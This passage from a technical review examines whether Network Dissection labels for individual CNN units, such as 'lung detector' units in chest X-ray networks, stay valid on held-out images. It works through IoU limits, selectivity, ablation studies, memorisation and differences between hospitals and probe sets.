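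| Ma and colleagues | Segmentation transformers, autoencoder features | Cancer scans, lesions and organ parts | IoU of 0.5 or more | Two radiologists agreed with all names shown | Unclear |

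## What it means for a unit to keep the same role

None of these studies labeled the same units on both training and held-out images. A researcher who did so would first have to decide what a unit must do on the held-out images to count as unchanged. The criterion could be that a lung detector gets the same label, gets about the same score, fires on lung tissue and little else, or has the same effect on the diagnosis.

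### Four claims about one unit

Let $D_1$ be the images on which researchers chose the unit's label and $D_2$ a set of new images.

Unit $k$ keeps the **same label** if Network Dissection also assigns it concept $c$ on $D_2$. This means $c$ again has the highest IoU of any concept on the list, and that IoU exceeds 0.04.

**Same score.** The IoU for the concept stays within a margin $\delta$ that the researcher fixes in advance:

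$$|\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}(D_2) - \mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}(D_1)| \leq \delta$$

**Same tissue and little else.** Most of the pixels on which the unit fires lie on the concept. IoU alone cannot establish this, because it combines two quantities. Precision $p$ is the share of firing pixels that lie on the concept, and coverage $r$ is the share of the concept's pixels on which the unit fires. Together they fix the score:

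$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{r} - 1}$$

A unit that fires only inside the lungs but covers a tenth of them has precision $p = 1$ and recall $r = 0.1$. A unit that covers the lungs completely, and nine times as much area elsewhere, has $p = 0.1$ and $r = 1$. Both have an IoU of 0.1, but only the first is selective. The pixel counts have to include images that lack the concept, since a unit that fires there is responding to something else.

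**Same effect.** Switching the unit off changes the network's output by as much as before. For a unit in the last convolutional layer of a chest X-ray DenseNet, the formula for the disease score gives the change directly. Without unit $k$, the score for finding $c$ falls by

$$\Delta_{k,c} = w_{c,k}\,\bar f_k$$

These claims are progressively stronger, but a stronger one can be true when a weaker one is false. For example, if the lungs are outlined more crudely in the new films, a unit may lose its label while its effect on the diagnosis stays the same.

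The invented numbers below show how a weaker claim can hold while a stronger one fails.

| Example | Measurement | Labelling films | New films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label holds, score falls | IoU for lungs | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| | IoU for the next-best concept | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Score holds, selectivity falls | Lung pixels | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| | Firing pixels | 150 | 300 |
| | Firing pixels inside the lungs | 150 | 170 |
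| | IoU for lungs | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| | Precision | 100% | 57% |
| Selectivity holds, effect falls | Average activation | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| | Weight for the finding | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| | Effect on the score | 0.40 | 0.20 |

In the second example, the unit fires on twice as many pixels, and 43% of them now lie outside the lungs. The overlap and the union grow by almost the same factor, so the IoU barely changes.

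The third example depends on how the researcher sets the activation threshold. If every activation is half as strong on the new films and the researcher recomputes the threshold there, the same top 0.5% of positions still exceed it. The firing mask, the IoU and the precision don't change, but the unit adds half as much to the disease score. A researcher who kept the old threshold would see the unit fire on far fewer pixels.

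The same change in score can affect the diagnosis more in one image than in another. Lowering a score of 0.2 by 0.4 reduces the probability from 0.55 to 0.45, which could reverse a decision. Lowering a score of 3 by the same amount reduces the probability only from 0.95 to 0.93. A study that reports "the same effect" therefore has to specify which output it measured.

### Four hard cases

A unit that fires on any dark region can be labelled a lung detector and keep that label on new films. Air lets X-rays through, so the lungs look dark on an ordinary film, as do the air beside the patient and gas in the stomach. The unit would therefore overlap the lung masks, and the concept list of Khakzar and colleagues has no "dark area" mask that could outscore them. On new films with the same framing, the unit would probably keep its label and its score. Wide margins beside the body would lower its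 precision. It would also stop firing where fluid has turned part of a lung white, which is where a doctor would most want a lung detector to work. The unit responds to darkness in all these films, so its behaviour is stable, but the label was wrong from the start. A stable label therefore does not show that a unit detects the concept it is named after.

A unit may fire where the lungs usually lie because feature maps can carry information about position, even though a kernel performs the same calculation everywhere in the image. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found a surprising amount of this information in commonly used networks. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) locates it in individual channels and describes how researchers first found it. They froze a trained network and fitted a small extra module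 to predict, from the feature maps alone, a smooth gradient marking position in the image. The module succeeded at many depths of the network. A significant cause of the position information was zero padding, the border of zeros that programs add so that the kernel can also cover the edge of an image. Kernels near the edge meet these zeros, and later layers can pass the information inwards.

These networks were not medical, but a chest X-ray network with zero padding has the same source of information about position. A unit that always fired at the upper left of the frame would pass as a lung detector on all films in which the patient stands in the usual place. It would keep its label and its score, and most of the pixels where it fired would lie inside the lungs. Even a large number of held-out films from the same hospital could not reveal the error, which would show up only in films where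 the lungs lie elsewhere. A later section describes controls for this.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found in *Net2Vec* that feature maps often help to encode several concepts. Network Dissection labels each unit with only its best-matching concept, so the label of such a unit can depend on the mix of patients. For example, suppose a unit fires on 100 pixels of the heart in every film and, in films with consolidation, on 100 pixels of the consolidation as well. The heart mask has 850 pixels, the consolidation mask has 800, and the two do not overlap.

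Under the chest X-ray rule, only films with consolidation count towards that concept's score, which is 100/(800 + 200 − 100) = 0.111 whatever share of the films show it. The heart's score depends on that share, because the unit's firing on consolidation enlarges the union. If 80% of the films show consolidation, the heart scores 100/930 = 0.108 and the unit is labelled a consolidation detector. If 20% do, the heart scores 100/870 = 0.115 and the unit is labelled a heart detector. The label changes even though the unit responds to each kind of film in the same way. On either set, neither label fits the claim that the unit responds to "little else".

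**A concept spread over several units.** Fong and Vedaldi also found that most concepts need several feature maps. Their method learns a weight for every map, so that the weighted sum of the maps outlines the concept as well as possible:

$$S_c(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_k v_{c,k}\,A_k(\mathbf{x})$$

Network Dissection corresponds to the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses both methods as baselines, along with a version limited to 16 maps, the number that Fong and Vedaldi recommended for objects.

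Whether a single unit keeps its label can be weak evidence of how well the network represents the concept. If 30 units each covered a different thirtieth of the lungs and nothing else, each would have an IoU of 0.033 and get no label, although together they would locate the lungs exactly. With 16 units each covering a different sixteenth, every unit would score 0.063 and be labeled a lung detector, but switching one off might change little because the other 15 remain.

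Researchers use sparse autoencoders partly to avoid such mixtures, as Ma and colleagues did for cancer segmentation models, but the autoencoders can also split a concept. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the activations of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer, using scene photographs with outlined objects. A single concept was often spread over several features, and the map of the best one had holes inside the object.

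To measure the splitting, the researchers found the feature that best matched each kind of object and computed its F1 score over patches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

A feature's F1 score for an object is $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$, where $TP$ counts the patches where the feature fires on the object, $FP$ those where it fires elsewhere, and $FN$ those where it misses the object. The best single feature's F1 was divided by the F1 of a linear classifier that could combine all the activations, and this ratio was averaged over the objects that the classifier recognised reliably. The best single feature reached 57.5% of the classifier's score in the autoencoder that keeps the 16 strongest features per patch, and 48.0% with 256 features per patch.

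Mencattini and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which scores each patch separately, regardless of its position. The objective therefore does not favour one feature that covers a whole object over several that cover pieces of it. When they added a term that rewards agreement between neighbouring patches, the figure rose from 57.5% to 65.4%, but the share of the original activations' variance that the autoencoder reproduced fell from 70.4% to 52.4%.

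The researchers computed these scores on held-out photographs, but they appear to have picked the best feature for each object on the same photographs, and they counted only photographs that contain the object. Both choices favour high scores, so the splitting may be somewhat worse than reported. Nobody has shown that autoencoders split lungs or tumours to the same degree, but using autoencoder features instead of units does not by itself guarantee one concept per feature.

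### From overlap to role

The hard cases show how much a reader has to assume to infer a unit's role in the network from a measured overlap. The argument for calling a unit a lung detector is as follows.

1. On the probe images, the unit's strongest activations overlap the lung masks by more than the cutoff, and by more than they overlap any other listed concept.
2. They do so because the unit responds to lungs, and not to something that usually coincides with lungs.
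3. The unit fires on little else.
4. The network uses the unit's response to lungs when it computes its output.
5. All of this also holds on images of new patients.

Together, these premises imply that the unit works as a lung detector in new patients. Network Dissection tests only premise 1. The dark-region and position units satisfy premise 1 but violate premise 2. Most published criticism concerns premises 3 and 4.

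### Are labelled units selective?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested premise 3 for photographs. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures through AlexNet, an early object classifier, and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. Most of these must have been AlexNet's training images, so unfamiliar pictures cannot explain any lack of selectivity.

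One unit seemed to be an excellent detector of monarch butterflies, since 59 of the 60 pictures that activated it most showed one. It belongs to a fully connected layer, so it gives one number per picture instead of a map. Earlier researchers had accepted units as object detectors when more than 75% of their top pictures showed the object. But those 59 pictures are only about 5% of the 1,241 monarch pictures in the collection, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all.

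Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separated butterflies from everything else. They measured separation by informedness, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector:

$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Recall is the share of butterfly pictures above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other pictures below it. The unit reached 0.82, but Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the pictures above this threshold did not show butterflies.

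That last figure sounds worse than it is, because butterflies made up only 0.17% of the pictures. A hypothetical unit that responded to 95% of the butterflies and only 5% of the other pictures would have about 1,180 butterflies and 36,000 other pictures above its threshold, so 97% of those pictures would still not be butterflies. Gale and colleagues call this share the false-alarm rate, but the term more often means the share of non-butterfly pictures that exceed the threshold, which is at most about 18% for a unit with an informedness of 0.82.

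Their test of Network Dissection labels is harder to dismiss. They took 49 units that Zhou and colleagues had labelled as bus detectors in three networks and ran 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of them labelled as buses, through the networks. The table gives the number of buses among the 100 pictures that activated each unit most.

| Network | Bus detectors | IoU | Buses in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
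| VGG-16, trained on scenes | 7 | 0.04–0.15 | 8–53 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on scenes | 17 | 0.04–0.17 | 0–41 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on objects | 25 | 0.04–0.11 | 0–58 |

A random set of 100 pictures would include fewer than one bus on average, so the better units clearly respond to something that buses have. All 49 units also had a higher average activation for buses than for other pictures. But in the GoogLeNet trained on objects, the unit with the highest IoU had no pictures filed as buses among its top 100. Some pictures filed under other headings may have had a bus in the background, which would make the units look worse than they are, but this is unlikely to explain why that unit had none.

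Gale and colleagues accept that the definition of "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that a unit could reasonably count as one if, at some threshold, it responds to most members of the category and most of the things it responds to belong to the category. Only three of the 49 bus units met the second condition among their top 100 pictures, of which 52%, 53% and 58% were buses. Those 100 pictures could include at most a fifth of the buses, so these three units did not meet the first condition at that threshold.

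This criticism also applies to medical labels for findings such as pneumonia, because the chest X-ray rule excludes films without the finding. For the lungs themselves, the question is which pixels the unit fires on.

The usual threshold also makes the first half of the standard impossible to meet. With 7 × 7 maps, a unit can fire on at most 245 of 1,000 films, so no unit could respond to the lungs in most patients. A test of selectivity would need a lower threshold.

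### Does the network use them?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, takes a philosophical approach and concentrates on premise 4. By his definition, part of a model represents a concept only if it activates on instances of the concept, which he calls coactivation, and if removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's functional role in the prediction. He finds the evidence that single units meet either condition weak.

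On coactivation, he points out that even the best examples shown in the original Network Dissection paper have an IoU of about 30%, that the paper gives no reason for the 0.04 cutoff, and that up to 37 units of one network share the label "airplane". But the activation threshold limits the scores. A unit that fires on 0.5% of the pixels, always inside an object that covers 5% of them, cannot score above 0.10. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence against the units than he suggests, though they are not evidence that the units are selective.

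His argument about function relies on *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018). They switched off single units in networks that classify photographs and measured accuracy on validation images. Switching off a unit that responded to beds lowered a scene classifier's overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but its accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Switching off a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one of the 365 scene classes by over 10%.

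Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that single units matter to particular classes. Freiesleben reads the same results as a small effect, about 8% on average with one extreme case, and expects that removing all 37 airplane units would make little difference to airplane recognition. There is some support for his reading in the study's results, since a unit's IoU with its concept predicted how much removing the unit damaged its most affected class less well than the unit's preference for that class did.

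Bau and colleagues removed units in groups from the last convolutional layer (512 units) of a 16-layer scene classifier. The four units whose individual removal most harmed recognition of ski resorts were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree. The researchers then measured how well the network told ski resorts from other scenes, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
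|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All but the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy over all 365 scenes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. Across scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that scene, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy on that scene by only 3.6 points on average.

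These results make it doubtful that whole groups of related units can be removed without much harm. They also bear on premise 5, because units that ranked as important on the training images evidently still mattered on the validation images. This is the best evidence in these studies that an effect on the output carries over to held-out images, although it comes from groups of 20 units in a network for photographs.

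It does not quite meet Freiesleben's challenge, because the researchers chose the units by their importance and looked at the labels afterwards. A direct test would choose them by label, as Bau and colleagues did in a network that generates pictures of churches. They removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees, and the area covered by trees in 10,000 generated pictures fell by 53.3%, while buildings stayed much the same. Switching on 20 door units added doors in sensible places, such as where a window had been, but almost never in the sky. The units evidently help to produce the objects they are labelled with. But nearly half the tree pixels remained, and the result may not carry over to a classifier, which may or may not rely on trees.

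In medicine, Ngan and colleagues chose units by label, and their result supports Freiesleben's view, since their network lost only about three points of accuracy without its labelled units. It is also less clear what "functional role" would mean for a lung detector, since a pneumonia classifier has no lung output that removing the detector could damage. One might expect the removal to lower scores for lung diseases more than the score for an enlarged heart. A later section covers how to design such a test.

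### The airplane unit

The airplane unit described earlier is the main evidence that a label fits images the network has never seen. Bau and colleagues labelled it in the same scene classifier, whose training labels included airfields, hangars and runways but no airplanes.

On ImageNet, the unit's balanced accuracy, the average of its recall and specificity, was 85.6%. This equals an informedness of 2 × 0.856 − 1 = 0.71, lower than the 0.82 of the butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues refused to call a detector. The airplane unit's test was harder because it used new pictures and a concept the unit never had a label for. But if the unit responded to 85.6% of the airplanes and 14.4% of the other pictures, only about 1% of the pictures above its threshold would show airplanes, which are two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The two groups of researchers agree more on the facts than their conclusions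 suggest. Units like these carry information about an object, even in new pictures, but are poor at identifying it on their own.

### Which claim "lung detector" needs

A unit called a "lung detector" keeps that role if it fires on lung tissue and little else in films of new patients. Keeping the same label is not enough, since a unit can do so while 43% of its firing pixels lie outside the lungs. The IoU score does not have to stay the same, because it would change if the new patients had larger lungs, even if the unit still fired only inside them. The test images also have to include cases that separate lungs from darkness and from their usual place in the frame. Otherwise, a unit that only tracks darkness or position would pass.

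Saying that a unit keeps the same role does not require a claim about its effect on the network's output, just as a smoke detector with a disconnected alarm still detects smoke. But a researcher who says that a network "looks at the lungs" to diagnose pneumonia is making a claim about the output, which needs evidence from ablation. In the decision tree that Ngan and colleagues built, the rules determine how the hilum units affect the diagnosis, so the open question is whether those units still respond to the hilum, and to little else, in the next patient's film.

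## Why a label can change when the images change

The hilum units in that decision tree have the same weights for every film, so if their label no longer fits new films, the cause is the films, the masks or the scoring rule. New films can differ from the labelling films in contrast, how much of the frame an organ fills, the mix of diseases, hospital markings, and whether the network trained on them. Some labels will also change by chance, because any set of films is a sample.

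If the new patients come from the hospital that supplied the training films, most of these differences are small, and label changes are probably due mainly to chance and to the network overfitting its training films. Films from a second hospital can differ in all of these ways at once.

### Weaker activations

On new films, a researcher can keep the activation threshold from the labelling films (a frozen threshold) or set a new one that 0.5% of the new activations exceed (a re-estimated threshold).

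The two choices can give opposite verdicts on the same unit. Suppose the unit's activations follow an exponential distribution, so that the share above a value $t$ is $e^{-t/s}$ for some scale $s$. The threshold that 0.5% exceed is then $T = s \ln 200 \approx 5.3\,s$. Now suppose every activation is 20% weaker on the new films, perhaps because they have less contrast. The scale falls to $0.8s$, and the share above the old threshold becomes

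$$q' = e^{-T/(0.8s)} = 0.005^{1/0.8} \approx 0.0013$$

If activation strength drops by one fifth, almost three quarters of the firing pixels are lost. The table continues the example for a concept that covers 5% of every film and always contains 80% of the firing pixels.

| | Firing pixels | Shared with concept | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling films | 0.500% | 0.400% | 5.100% | 0.078 |
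| New films, re-estimated threshold | 0.500% | 0.400% | 5.100% | 0.078 |
| New films, frozen threshold | 0.133% | 0.106% | 5.027% | 0.021 |

With the frozen threshold, the unit's IoU falls well below the cutoff of 0.04, so the unit loses its label. The size of the drop depends on the shape of the distribution. If the share above $t$ shrank more slowly, in proportion to $1/t^3$, about half the firing pixels would remain and the IoU would be 0.041, just enough to keep the label.

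A re-estimated threshold shows whether the unit's strongest responses still fall on the concept, regardless of their absolute strength, while a frozen threshold shows whether the unit still responds as strongly as it did when it was labeled. The frozen threshold is closer to what happens when a clinic uses the network, because the later layers receive the weaker activations without adjustment. It also keeps the new films out of the unit's definition, whereas a re-estimated threshold uses their activations, though not their masks.

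Re-estimating the threshold can also create a label. Suppose a unit responds strongly to consolidation and faintly to the heart, and the new films come from 1,000 healthy people. The new threshold has to let 245 of the 49,000 grid positions through, and all of them now lie on the heart. If the heart covers 5 of the 49 positions in each film, or 5,000 in total, the IoU is 245/5,000 = 0.049, enough to label the unit a heart detector. With the frozen threshold, no position would pass and the unit would get no label, which is a fairer description of a consolidation detector in healthy people.

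### Organ size

An organ can be too large for any unit to detect, at least under the usual rule. Suppose a share $q$ of the pixels fires on images in which the organ fills a share $a$, and $q$ is no larger than $a$. The overlap cannot exceed $q$ and the union cannot be smaller than $a$, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} \leq \frac{q}{a}$$

A unit reaches this limit only if every firing pixel lies inside the organ. With $q = 0.005$ and a cutoff of 0.04, no unit can reach the cutoff for an organ that fills more than 0.005/0.04 = 12.5% of every image. The sizes in the table are illustrative.

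| Share of the image the organ fills | Highest possible IoU | Firing pixels that must lie inside it to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 12% (one lung) | 0.042 | 96% |
| 25% (both lungs) | 0.02 | Impossible |

A label changes easily when the unit's IoU is close to the limit. For example, a unit that fires only inside the left lung, which fills 12% of each labelling film, has an IoU of 0.0417 and counts as a left-lung detector. If another clinic crops its films so that everything appears 5% wider and taller, the lung fills 13.2% of the frame and the IoU drops to 0.038. The unit loses its label although it still fires only inside the lung. It also loses its label if the lung stays the same size but 5% of the firing pixels fall just outside it, which lowers the IoU to 0.0395. That shift would be too small to notice on a 7 × 7 grid. The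 same shift would lower the IoU of a unit for a concept that fills 1% of the image from 0.50 to 0.46, and that unit would keep its label.

The IoU limit is higher when only some of the probe images have lung masks. Khakzar and colleagues set each threshold over all the images in their dataset but sum the IoU only over images that contain the concept. If a tenth of the images have lung masks and the unit fires only on those, its firing share there is 5%, and the limit for both lungs rises from 0.02 to 0.20. Drawing lung masks for the remaining images would improve the dataset but could push the same unit below the cutoff. Bau and colleagues later set the threshold so that 1% of pixels fire, which doubles the limit everywhere, but the limit for both lungs is then exactly 0.04, which a detector has to exceed.

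Small differences in the size of very small findings can also change a label. Suppose one active position on the 7 × 7 grid becomes a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, and a detector needs an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.04. A 7 × 7 pixel nodule that lies wholly inside the patch gives an IoU of 49/1,024 = 0.048, which passes. A 6 × 6 pixel nodule gives 0.035, which fails. A network with nodule detectors on one collection could therefore have none on a collection with slightly smaller nodules.

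### Images the network has already seen

A unit may respond differently to new images than to the training images. The published evidence for this is indirect.

The most relevant experiments are by Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*. They studied self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, in many cases by making two altered versions of the same image produce similar outputs. To find out whether a network has memorised an image, they compare it with a second network whose training set lacked that image. Let $d_f$ be the distance between the outputs for two altered versions of the image in the network that trained on it, and $d_g$ the distance in the network that did not. The memorisation score is

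$$m = \frac{d_g - d_f}{d_g + d_f}$$

A score of 0 means it made no difference whether the network had seen the image. Wang and colleagues computed the score layer by layer for a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. The average rose from 0.09 in the first layer to 0.31 in the eighth. A score of 0.31 means the two versions lie about 1.9 times as far apart in the network that never saw the image as in the one that did. For the 50 most memorised images, the score in the eighth layer was 0.82, or a factor of ten.

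They also measured how sensitive single units, including single channels of convolutional layers, were to individual training images. A significant fraction of the units in self-supervised networks had memorised particular images. In networks trained with labels, like most of the medical networks in the earlier sections, the units were sensitive to whole classes instead. That is reassuring for the stability of concept labels, since a unit tuned to pneumonia films in general should also respond to new ones. Mammo-CLIP may be closer to the self-supervised case, because it learned to match individual mammograms with their reports.

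In Wang and colleagues' networks, atypical images caused more memorisation than ordinary ones, and the units that memorised most corresponded to the most atypical images. Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Maini and colleagues switched off units in networks trained with labels until the network changed its answer for an image, and found that only a few units were responsible for memorised outliers.

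The activation threshold is so strict that a few memorised films could determine a label. Only 245 positions fire in 1,000 films, and five films of 49 positions each could contain them all. In the extreme case, a unit that responded very strongly to five memorised training films would get its label entirely from them. On held-out films, it would not fire under the frozen threshold, and if the threshold were re-estimated, its mask could fall almost anywhere.

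Other studies detect traces of training images but do not measure how large they are in any one unit. *Déjà Vu* (2018) presents a statistical test for whether a given set of images was used to train a convolutional network, and a method that does not need the network's last layers for inferring whether a single image was used. The earlier layers, which contain the feature maps, must therefore hold some trace of the training images. *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) tests features that occurred in a single training image. In chest films, an unusual device or a handwritten mark could be a unique feature of this kind. On average, the networks were more confident in the associated label when the unique feature was present than when a random feature replaced it, but some of the 100 features tested had no such effect.

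In the extreme case, a network can only memorise its training images. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks on images with random labels, which leave nothing general to learn. Networks that started from different random weights fitted the same labels but disagreed on unseen images, unlike networks that had learned a real task, so their behaviour on training images did not predict their behaviour on new ones. Medical networks are far from this extreme, but programs often extract their training labels from written reports and can get them wrong, and a network can fit a wrong label only by memorising the image.

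These experiments make memorisation a plausible cause of label changes, but they give little indication of how large its effect is, because none of them used medical images or computed the IoU of a unit with a concept. Memorisation is probably a minor cause for "lung", since every training film shows lungs, but it could be a major cause for a rare finding with a few dozen training examples. Choosing between versions of a network based on validation images, as CheXNet's developers did, also limits memorisation.

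### Two probe sets for the same units

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested what happens to unit labels when only the probe images change. They took an 18-layer network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and applied Network Dissection to its penultimate layer, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both are parts of Broden, and neither is the network's training set. On each set, 123 units exceeded the cutoff for some concept.

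About half of these units changed their label substantially. Ramaswamy and colleagues report 60 such units in the main text and 69 in the appendix, without explaining the difference. The appendix lists all 69 with the scores of both labels on both sets, so readers can check that figure. Some examples are below.

| Unit | ADE20k label | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal | Pascal label | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal |
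|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | bed | 0.079 | 0.008 | airplane | 0.0 | 0.086 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | 0.006 | TV monitor | 0.0 | 0.086 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | 0.005 | bus | 0.0 | 0.279 |
| 383 | bed | 0.069 | 0.010 | curtain | 0.064 | 0.079 |
| 131 | signboard | 0.043 | 0.060 | body | 0.0 | 0.069 |

A unit's label can change even if the unit does the same thing, because the two sets have different vocabularies and one may have no masks for that label. The many scores of exactly 0.0 fit this explanation. For example, Pascal's "bus" scores 0.0 on ADE20k for every unit on the list, evidently because ADE20k labels buses "autobus".

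Differences in vocabulary between the two image sets explain only some of the label changes. "Autobus" was available when Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled unit 257 on ADE20k, but the procedure picks the highest score, and "tent" won with 0.042. "Autobus" therefore scored no more than 0.042, whereas "bus" scored 0.279 on Pascal, and a difference in names cannot explain that gap. "Bed" has masks in both sets, yet unit 412's score for it fell from 0.079 on ADE20k to 0.008 on Pascal. For roughly half of the 69 units, the ADE20k label scored above zero on Pascal, so the concept must exist there, but the score still exceeded 0.04 in only five of these units. In about 30 units, then, a concept that both sets contain stopped fitting.

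A second explanation is that the units respond to several things. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both labels on the same set. Their check is inconclusive where one set lacks the other's concept. Unit 446, for instance, might respond to large flat rectangles in both sets, which would make it a pool-table detector in one and a TV detector in the other.

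Even units that kept their label scored very differently on the two image sets. Unit 438 is a plane detector on both, but its IoU is 0.045 on ADE20k and 0.235 on Pascal. With a cutoff of 0.05, it would lose the label on ADE20k.

The researchers suspect that the differences come from what the images show. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. The same label can also cover different kinds of images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal lying on a bed with little of the room around it, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. A unit that responds to neatly made beds would match ADE20k's bedrooms much better than Pascal's.

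Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how far each probe set is from the network's training images by retraining the network's last layer on the probe set to reproduce the network's own predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. The researchers recommend probe images that resemble the training images, but warn that collecting concept labels for the training set itself may lead to overfitting. In medicine, this advice favours images of new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training images.

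They found a similar instability in concept directions, the weighted combinations of activations that Corbetta and colleagues used for eye photographs. They fitted directions for 32 concepts with masks in both sets, so the vocabulary objection does not apply. The directions detected their concepts well on both sets, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept was below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. This is weaker evidence of instability than it looks, because a layer with hundreds of units usually has many directions that separate the same two groups of images, so two accurate directions need not be alike.

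ADE20k and Pascal differ far more than two groups of patients from one hospital do, so probably fewer than half of the labels would change between training and held-out films. The comparison also lacks a baseline for how many labels would differ between two random halves of ADE20k.

### Hospitals and scanners

Medical image collections differ in ways people may not notice. In the classic study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks of CheXNet's design on chest X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. They tested the networks on new patients from both sources and from a group of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

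| Trained on | New patients, same source | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

Performance was significantly worse at other hospitals in three of these five comparisons. The Indiana set had only 39 films with pneumonia, so the two smaller drops there may also be real. Memorisation cannot explain the differences, because all the figures come from patients outside the training set.

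The high score of 0.931 comes largely from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, and ranking films only by hospital reached 0.861. Zech and colleagues then trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for over 99.9% of the test films from each. On average, 36 of the 49 positions in the final grid could each identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right were especially influential, but the signal was spread over most of the film.

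The differences behind these diagnostic results can also change unit labels, in at least three ways. First, the prevalence of the disease can differ. Suppose pneumonia fills 8% of each film that shows it, and a unit fires on a tenth of the pneumonia pixels and on another 0.226% of the pixels in every film. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia then covers 2.74% of all pixels. Under the rule of Zhou and colleagues, which also counts films without the finding, the IoU is 0.274/(2.74 + 0.226) = 0.092. At the NIH, pneumonia covers 0.096% of all pixels, and the IoU is 0.0096/(0.096 + 0.226) = 0.030. The unit is therefore labelled a pneumonia detector at Mount Sinai but gets no label at the NIH, although it responds to films in the same way at both. Under the chest X-ray rule, which counts only films with pneumonia, the IoU is 0.8/(8 + 0.226) = 0.097 at both hospitals, as long as the researcher keeps the threshold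 fixed.

Markers such as the metal tokens can push an organ out of a unit's mask. Suppose a unit fires on 245 heart positions in 1,000 films from a hospital without tokens, and the heart covers 5,000 positions, so the IoU is 0.049. At a second hospital, each of 1,000 films has a token that covers one grid position, and the unit responds to the token more strongly than to the heart. With a re-estimated threshold, the 245 strongest positions are all tokens and the heart score is zero. With the frozen threshold, the unit fires on 245 heart positions and 1,000 tokens, and the IoU is 245/6,000 = 0.041. The unit keeps its label as a heart detector although 80% of its firing positions are now on metal tokens. Unlike in the example with weaker activations, the frozen threshold gives the higher score here.

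Differences in scanners and software can also change a unit's label. Within Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency films with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand, after a network had separated the two groups without error. The unit from the previous section that fires on any dark region would look like a lung detector on the ward films. On the emergency films, where the lungs are white, it would presumably fire on the bones and the heart instead.

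### Dates and logos

Zech and colleagues compared films of different patients, so disease, anatomy and markings all varied together. Adding a mark to an existing image isolates the mark's effect, because everything else stays the same. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) did this with 40 photographs of the back of the eye, ten from each of four public collections. It examined three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

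The researchers tested MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a general vision-language model that answers questions about the image. For each concept, they blacked out parts of the photograph in many combinations and recorded how the system's response changed, to work out which regions it depended on. They then added a date or the logo of Britain's National Health Service to the photograph and repeated the analysis. The overlap between the two sets of regions, calculated like an IoU, measures how stable the explanation was. The ranges are across the four collections.

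| Concept | MedSAM, date | MedSAM, logo | Vision-language model, date | Vision-language model, logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.43–0.60 | 0.25–0.51 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Blood vessels | 0.66–0.72 | 0.25–0.43 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Optic disc | 0.96–0.98 | 0.45–0.99 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.43–0.67 |

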